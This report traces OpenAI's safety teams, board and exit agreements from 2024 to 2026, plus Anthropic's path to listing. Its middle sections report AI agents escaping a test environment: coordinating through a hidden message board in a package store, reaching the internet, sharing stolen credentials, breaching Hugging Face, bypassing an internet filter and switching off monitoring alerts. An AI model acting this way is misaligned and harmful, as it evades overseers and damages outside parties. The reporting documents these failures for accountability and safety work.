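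OpenAI published some of the team's research after the team closed. A June 2024 study used sparse autoencoders, a tool DeepMind's researchers later moved away from, to pick out millions of patterns in GPT-4's internal activity. Leike and Sutskever were among its authors. Another paper that month described a model that helps people find errors in code written by ChatGPT, which continued Leike's earlier work on models that criticise summaries. A July paper described how to train a strong model to solve maths problems in a way that a weaker model could check.

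The projects were therefore far enough along to survive the team's closure. But papers published within two months of the closure mostly reflect work the team did before it, with the people and computing power it had then.

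## OpenAI's safety teams from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI had safety groups besides Superalignment, and most of its safety staff stayed when that team closed. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that those who left had not coordinated and were "sort of individually giving up". John Schulman, a co-founder who had been leading alignment research, went to Anthropic in August 2024. OpenAI continued the research, and by 2026 Mia Glaese was its head of alignment.

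Four other groups matter for what happened next.

| Group | Purpose | Leaders | Dates and fate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world could cope with AGI | Miles Brundage | Closed October 2024, staff moved to other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's mission inside the company | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to early 2026, seven staff moved to other teams |
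| Safety Systems | Make the models that customers use safe | Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke, then Saachi Jain | Formed in 2023, under a joint head of research and safety since July 2026 |
| Preparedness | Test models for catastrophic risks and plan safeguards | Aleksander Madry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then Dylan Scandinaro | Formed October 2023, current status disputed |

### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018 and was its senior adviser on AGI readiness when he resigned in October 2024. In an essay published the day he resigned, he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading developer, nor the world was ready for AGI. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

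He left partly because OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's writing from so many angles, that he could not publish on all the topics he considered important. He thought a company could reasonably set some limits on publishing, and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too restrictive for him. He also wanted to be less biased, since it is hard to be impartial about one's employer, and he felt he had done much of what he had come to do. Fortune (2024) noted an earlier dispute over publications, in which Altman berated Helen Toner, then a director, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

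OpenAI closed the team when Brundage left. Its economists moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and some of its projects went to Achiam's Mission Alignment team. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, resigned about a month later. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* described her exit as one of a series of resignations by people who often cited changes in OpenAI's culture and too little investment in safety.

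### Mission Alignment

Achiam's colleagues had given him a golden jackass for arguing with Musk about safety. Altman announced Achiam's new role on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati said she was leaving. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the mission alignment team existed to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. That purpose is closer to policy and company culture than to alignment research.

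OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that this was a routine reorganisation and that the other members were doing similar work elsewhere in the company, but couldn't say where.

TechCrunch made the closure sound like a much bigger loss for technical research than it was. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, described the group as OpenAI's internal unit for alignment. He explained its work by quoting a post from the company's Alignment Research blog and a job advertisement for "the Alignment team". The advertisement describes technical research on methods for making AI follow human intent, including in adversarial and high-stakes situations. OpenAI also still had a head of alignment five months later. Ropek very probably confused two teams with similar names. Gizmodo made a related guess, writing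 that Mission Alignment seemed to be the successor to Superalignment.

The staff kept their jobs, but it is harder to trace what happened to their function. Some of Brundage's projects went to a team that lasted about 16 months, and its leader left the company in July 2026.

### Safety Systems and Preparedness

Safety Systems did most of the safety work on products. It had more than 80 people when its head, Lilian Weng, left in November 2024. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst, replaced her. Stan (2026) writes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Heidecke's work covered model alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and rule-based rewards. With rule-based rewards, a model grades answers against written rules during training, so people do not have to judge each one.

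The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up under MIT professor Aleksander Madry, had the narrower job of finding out whether the company's models could help cause a catastrophe and planning safeguards. In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which covered cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

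Under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

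Under these rules, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's management makes the decision, which Preparedness staff cannot veto, and a committee of the board oversees management.

The team has also had trouble keeping a leader. OpenAI moved Madry to research on reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in 2025, and Altman advertised for a new head that December. Dylan Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and held the job for about six months.

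### The July 2026 reorganisation

*OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), published in Wired on 10 July 2026, reported that Heidecke had told staff he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had announced in a memo that OpenAI's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

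Chen gave his reasons in a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). "We are training models at a much faster cadence," he wrote, and the time between releases had fallen sharply, so safety work was harder to coordinate than ever before. He told Wired that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

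Meta had made much the same argument for moving its Responsible AI staff, and it has some merit here too. But shorter release cycles also put more pressure on anyone who wants to delay a model, and Glaese is now responsible for both research progress and safety. OpenAI gave Murati a similar dual role in 2020. By Stan's count, this is the second time in under two years that OpenAI has put its safety organisation under a research leader. Chen promised safety staff more influence over launches, which is weaker than a right to block one.

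Several other people with safety or ethics jobs left that summer. Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. She was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, according to *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* in Tom's Guide.

The heads of sales and operations were also leaving, which weakens the case for reading these exits as a protest or a purge. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes a wider turnover before an expected public offering, and one of its sources called the departures an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Greg Brockman took over ChatGPT and OpenAI's other main products and became second-in-command. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that some employees see the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability.

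### The dispute over Preparedness

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, and that the company called this streamlining. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety".

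News sites that had repeated the story responded differently to OpenAI's denial. Engadget apologized for the original report in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said that, as it understood the situation, the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin (2026) left the original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, in place and added OpenAI's reply above it, noting that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

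In both accounts, the work continues, different senior people are responsible for different risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI and now works on the implications of AI that improves itself, according to *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, a report by the Italian news agency Adnkronos.

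The three areas OpenAI named are the three that its framework tracks, so each has someone in charge. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overall view. Jain presumably does, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work, whereas Scandinaro had only Preparedness. "Disbanded" may be too strong. Still, OpenAI had spent months finding a head of Preparedness and then did without one, a few weeks after its own models had attacked another company.

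### The board above the teams

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, days after the Superalignment team closed. Altman, the company's chief executive, was one of its first members. He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair and it gained the power to delay a launch.

In October 2025, OpenAI's operating company became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, without caps on investors' profits. A year earlier, OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion on terms that would have turned the money into debt if it did not restructure, according to Gioino (2026) in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of OpenAI Group. Microsoft holds 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest.

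The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them, whatever its share of the profits. Gioino's claim that the nonprofit gave up 74% of its control therefore confuses ownership with control. A better objection is that the two boards started with almost the same members, so the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the conversion, but they let it go ahead in exchange for some safety terms. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. Kolter's committee stayed with the Foundation, and he sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. These powers are strong on paper, much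 stronger than any DeepMind's founders obtained from Google, but the committee depends on OpenAI's staff for information, as the directors did in 2023.

In May 2026 more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to reopen the deal. They argued that evidence from Musk's trial revealed governance failures and that the deal did not adequately protect the nonprofit's mission (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

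OpenAI also removed "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form. In the version for 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". In the form for 2024, released in November 2025, it is only to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gioino says "safely" was in every earlier filing, but in the texts she reproduces, it appears only in the version for 2022 and 2023. The earlier texts have "safe AI technology" instead. OpenAI said it had changed the wording to serve the same goal. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who noticed the change, thinks it will be harder to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither mission explicitly mentions it.

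He has a point about accountability, though the new wording is close to what OpenAI had used in its Charter since 2018, and the terms agreed with the attorneys general do mention safety. Who the directors are, and what managers tell them, probably matters more than the missing word.

OpenAI's 2025 structure remains in place after Musk lost in court. He had argued that the company betrayed its mission by becoming a for-profit business, as Arroyo (2026) mentions in *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*.

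### Who knew before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, so it had reduced their safeguards. Each AI agent (a copy of a model working on a task by itself) was supposed to be cut off from the internet and from the other agents, but the agents used an internal store of software packages to message each other and reach the internet.

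OpenAI's own timeline is unflattering. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- On 12 May an agent left the first note for other agents during a training run.
- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw forbidden internet access.
- On 4 July heavy use by agents crashed the package store. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests.
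- By 8 July the agents had a new message board and internet access again. From 10 to 13 July they found Hugging Face credentials, shared them and broke into the company's servers.
- On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity on its own systems.

Someone at OpenAI had therefore seen the most important warning sign about six weeks before the attack. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI has not named the team that saw the warning sign in May, and it is unclear whether its members were safety staff or whom they told. In August, OpenAI said it was still reviewing how its detection and response had worked.

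No manager is known to have overruled the warning, but the people who had it apparently could not have stopped the tests. Chen's merger might help, since he wanted better coordination, but it joined safety to research, and the security side led the July response. Wired reported the merger the day before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, so it was not a reaction to the breach. OpenAI was changing its head of safety during the attack, though there is no evidence that this made matters worse.

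The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Many safeguards inside AI companies, such as a safety team's sign-off or a committee's power to halt a release, apply at launch, so a model can do harm before they take effect.

On 26 August, OpenAI published its account of the attack on Hugging Face, and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) sets out the findings and what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

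### The pauses and the shelved model

After the breach, OpenAI quarantined the weights (learned numbers) of the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused this kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI also changed how it handled Astra, its next flagship model. In August it said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and moved parts of the testing into more isolated environments. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level. It still began releasing the model to selected organisations two days later, but because of the finding it reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

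OpenAI stopped work again later that month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI ended that run and paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools.

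Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

This is better evidence than most companies have offered that a safety finding can stop profitable work. Google has announced no comparable case. The shelved release is the most convincing example, because OpenAI acted on a test result before customers had the model, while it was competing with Anthropic for business and preparing to go public. The August pause is weaker evidence, because by then OpenAI's models had broken into another company and the whole industry was watching.

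It is harder to say what the episode means for the safety teams. The reports describe the decisions as OpenAI's, and it is unclear whether Jain, Glaese or Kolter's committee asked for them, or could have insisted if Altman had disagreed. Managers may also have had a commercial reason for caution, since another attack just before a share sale would have been very awkward. OpenAI also kept releasing other models. Its *Safety* page lists a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra from 26 October and the announcement of GPT-6 Cyber from 5 November. On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

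### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He claims that the company broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as saying the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

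Bonta blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", and called the attack one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI itself had told his office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so the figure does not refer to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents were still serious. According to the complaint, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

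Another allegation is about monitoring, a large part of safety staff's work. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cited OpenAI's own report from early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major AI labs have identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and strengthened safeguards, and said the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office. That week OpenAI also announced that it would give outside assessors access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement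 with four firms*.

Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. But this doesn't address Bonta's complaint that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, which OpenAI's own timeline partly supports.

The suit names both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee the company. Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, although the state could count violations in other ways. More seriously, Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it develops and tests models. If the court ordered those changes, a judge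 could enforce limits on testing that OpenAI's safety teams can only recommend.

No court has yet ruled on any of the claims. If OpenAI loses mainly because of incidents it reported itself, lawyers at OpenAI and other companies may want safety staff to write less down.

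## Equity, exit agreements and the freedom of safety staff to speak

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he at first said publicly only "I resigned", and hardly any other former employees were speaking publicly. On the day he gave his reasons, Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), which reported that OpenAI made departing staff choose between criticising the company and keeping equity they had already earned.

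### The exit papers

Equity often made up most of what an OpenAI employee expected to earn. It came in units that vested over time, and staff assumed that vested units were theirs to keep. But under terms OpenAI had used since 2019, a departing employee who didn't sign a general release within 60 days could lose every vested unit.

The release came with a non-disparagement agreement, which permanently barred those who signed from criticising the company. They also had to keep the agreement's existence secret, so they could not explain their silence.

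Some people got much less than 60 days to sign. In two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left very little time to find a lawyer and get advice on a lifelong contract. When one employee asked for another week, OpenAI replied that it required a signature within seven days. It warned another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing could affect their equity.

One man refused the first version and found a lawyer anyway. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him he would not be eligible for future tender offers, in which a private company lets current and former staff sell their shares. OpenAI's units did not trade on a stock exchange, so without tender offers he might have had to wait years to sell. OpenAI could exclude him from these sales and still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity.

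Suppose an engineer receives units worth $2 million that vest evenly over four years, and she leaves after three with $1.5 million vested. If she signs the exit agreement, she keeps the units but can never criticise OpenAI. If she refuses, OpenAI can cancel them, or leave them in her name but exclude her from tender offers, so that she can't turn them into cash. The threat works even if OpenAI never carries it out, because if she thinks there is a one in ten chance that it will, refusing means an expected loss of $150,000.

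Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company later, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. In a forum comment, he guessed that the equity would have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined but, unlike those who had signed, he could tell people about the choice he had faced.

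### Altman's apology and the release

The day after Piper's article, Altman posted that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier.

Vox then published the documents. Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day condition in plain language. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity. Those papers let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion" and decide who could take part in a tender offer. When Vox asked how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

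Altman's signature doesn't prove that he lied, because chief executives do sign papers they haven't read. But even if he didn't lie, he had not read the rules that governed much of his employees' pay. The clause had been in use for about five years and was unusual enough for a California employment lawyer to call it "egregious". Todor Markov, one of twelve former employees who tried to support Musk's lawsuit (Fortune, 2025), accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about what he had known, though this remains an allegation.

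On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. CNBC saw the memo. Its report, carried by NBC Los Angeles, quotes a spokesperson who said the company was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now. OpenAI also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones unless the clause bound both sides. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

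If the memo covered Kokotajlo, he lost nothing by refusing, though he could not have known that at the time. The memo dealt with the threat to cancel units more fully than the threat to block their sale. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it didn't expect this to change. That statement is more reassuring for former employees who join a competitor than for those who criticise OpenAI.

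The exit agreements were also in force during the board crisis of November 2023, so any former employee who had signed one and then publicly backed the directors against Altman would have risked their equity.

### Regulators and Anthropic

In July 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from going to regulators. They had already filed a formal complaint about OpenAI's agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. This charge is more serious than one of silencing critics on social media, because the SEC forbids companies to obstruct reports to it. On 1 August the Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the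 agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures.

Anthropic had a smaller problem of the same kind. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity, was now removing them, and would not enforce the old ones against anyone with a safety concern. He also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention the terms. The difference over equity matters because someone who turned down Anthropic's terms gave up severance pay and kept their shares. But Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over trust, used a version of this clause until outsiders started asking about it.

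### The Right to Warn and the law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo was among them, and six signed anonymously. They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
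2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had conceded most of the first principle two weeks earlier. The last principle is the hardest for any company to accept, because an employee has to judge when the other channels have failed, and competitors can also read whatever is made public. The signatories replied that ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they worried about were legal.

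California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of this gap. It protects employees of frontier developers (companies that train the largest models) whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports that the act has been breached, and reports of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Roughly, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed about their report.

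The act protects reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague authorized to investigate. It does not list journalists or outside safety groups. An engineer with no safety duties has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected lawbreaking.

Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. It would cover contractors and both current and former employees, and would protect reports of serious security vulnerabilities and dangers to the public. Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

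### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside investigation.

All three had co-written a 2025 paper, led by Korbak and Balesni, on chain of thought, the notes a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. People can read these notes to see what an agent is planning, and OpenAI's researchers used them to investigate the attack. In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning.

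The fullest account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. In August, Balesni and others wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it with him.

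On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

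The researchers then compared the reasons they had heard, which Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* collects.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
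| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |

Korbak said OpenAI put nothing in writing. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three fired safety researchers denied being The Information's source. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite".

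OpenAI answered the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the letter. The company said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox as such, which makes the reason Wang heard harder to understand.

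Neither side has proved its case. OpenAI has published no evidence that any of the three leaked anything, and Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters. Deleted messages can't settle the matter. The researchers' belief that OpenAI fired them for their views rests on the timing, the vague and differing reasons, and the lack of anything in writing. But OpenAI had tolerated a lot of open criticism in the preceding weeks. Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

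OpenAI is asking its remaining staff to believe an account they cannot check, though a company can have good legal and personal reasons not to publish a former employee's misconduct. Its account of an earlier firing was disputed. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

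SB 53 might not help the three much, even though Korbak and Balesni seem to be the kind of employee it covers. A warning to a manager can qualify for protection, but only if it concerns a specific and substantial danger, and the worry that future models may be harder to monitor is fairly general. The act does not list METR or Redwood as recipients of protected warnings.

Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations, to make sure its models can still be monitored, and to honour its promise to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and reports that all three have since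 described its terms for embedded evaluators as a retreat from that promise. Written rules on contact with outsiders would be better evidence that OpenAI agrees, and would take it very little effort to produce.

On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They wanted answers by 13 November on what the three had shared and why it justified dismissal. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, their letter also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, managers put the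 release schedule ahead of a relevant safety concern, which is more damaging than if the concern had never reached them.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Staff can also speak as a group, which makes it harder to single anyone out. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Wang had coined the term "pacing", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She counted 1,386 signatories, including herself, and guessed that they were 8% to 10% of all staff at the frontier companies, which would put those companies' total workforce at roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

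In September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, Dario Amodei and Altman both endorsed pacing. This made it safer for employees to support the idea, but the two chief executives could endorse the principle without agreeing on who should slow down, when, or by how much. OpenAI fired Wang within three weeks of Altman's endorsement, but she was one of more than a thousand signatories, so her firing is weak evidence about whether signing was dangerous.

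When OpenAI's staff signed the letter for Altman in November 2023, a share sale was pending, so they had a financial interest in what they demanded. The 2026 signatories, by contrast, asked for something that could reduce the value of their own equity, although a slowdown that applied to every company would not put any one company behind its competitors. Their letter shows that people who own shares may still publicly ask for restraint.

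### Does equity bias safety staff?

Equity may affect both what employees say and how they judge risks. Vox found that most departing employees who asked OpenAI for more time gave in and signed their exit agreements, which is good evidence that threatening people's equity keeps them silent. Any effect on what people believe is much harder to observe. A researcher with $1.5 million in units may honestly come to find a test result less alarming, and neither the researcher nor anyone else would be able to tell whether the equity was the reason.

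The main argument for giving safety staff equity is that it keeps experienced people at the companies that build the models. Shares that vest over several years give researchers a reason to stay through a bad reorganisation, and people who have worked at a company for years know which monitoring works and whom to call. If companies paid safety staff only a salary, many would presumably leave for teams that also offered shares, leaving the safety team with less experienced people.

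OpenAI's record only modestly supports this defence. Kokotajlo estimated that its AGI safety staff shrank by nearly half in 2024, despite the equity. Competitors can offer shares too, and several of those who left joined Anthropic. Equity seems to be better at keeping people in the industry than at a particular company.

The case against equity is strongest where the company keeps control of shares after an employee has earned them. Employees with vested shares want the company to do well, but they need to please its managers only if they need permission to sell. OpenAI's 2023 documents gave the company this power over people even after they had left. A company can give up this control and still use future vesting to keep its staff. A guaranteed right to take part in every tender offer would remove most of this control, and after a public listing staff could sell on the open market.

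## Anthropic's growth from research lab to product company

Four and a half years before it went public, Anthropic had a working chatbot and decided not to release it. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, beating the IPO record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the offering made thousands of employees millionaires.

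### From an unreleased chatbot to a $47 billion business

In a March 2023 statement of its views, Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed.

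Anthropic probably lost a big head start with customers by waiting, and few AI companies have given up so much for safety before anyone outside asked them to. But the race started anyway, and in 2022 Anthropic had hardly any customers to disappoint and its investors were mostly sympathetic.

At that stage safety research and product development overlapped heavily. In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method for training a model to be harmless with far fewer human labels. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. Then a model, instead of a person, picks the less harmful of two answers, and training rewards answers like the one picked. Anthropic used the method in its product, as OpenAI had done with RLHF.

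The 2023 launch created work that a research lab doesn't have. Anthropic now had to catch customers who misused Claude and test each new model before selling it. It also needed much more money, and that year Amazon and Google agreed to invest billions.

Growth accelerated sharply in 2025. Fortune (2026) puts annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at $4 billion in July 2025. By May 2026 it was above $47 billion, and on 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a listing. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and Anthropic took in slightly more than that in the third quarter alone. It had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, according to thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

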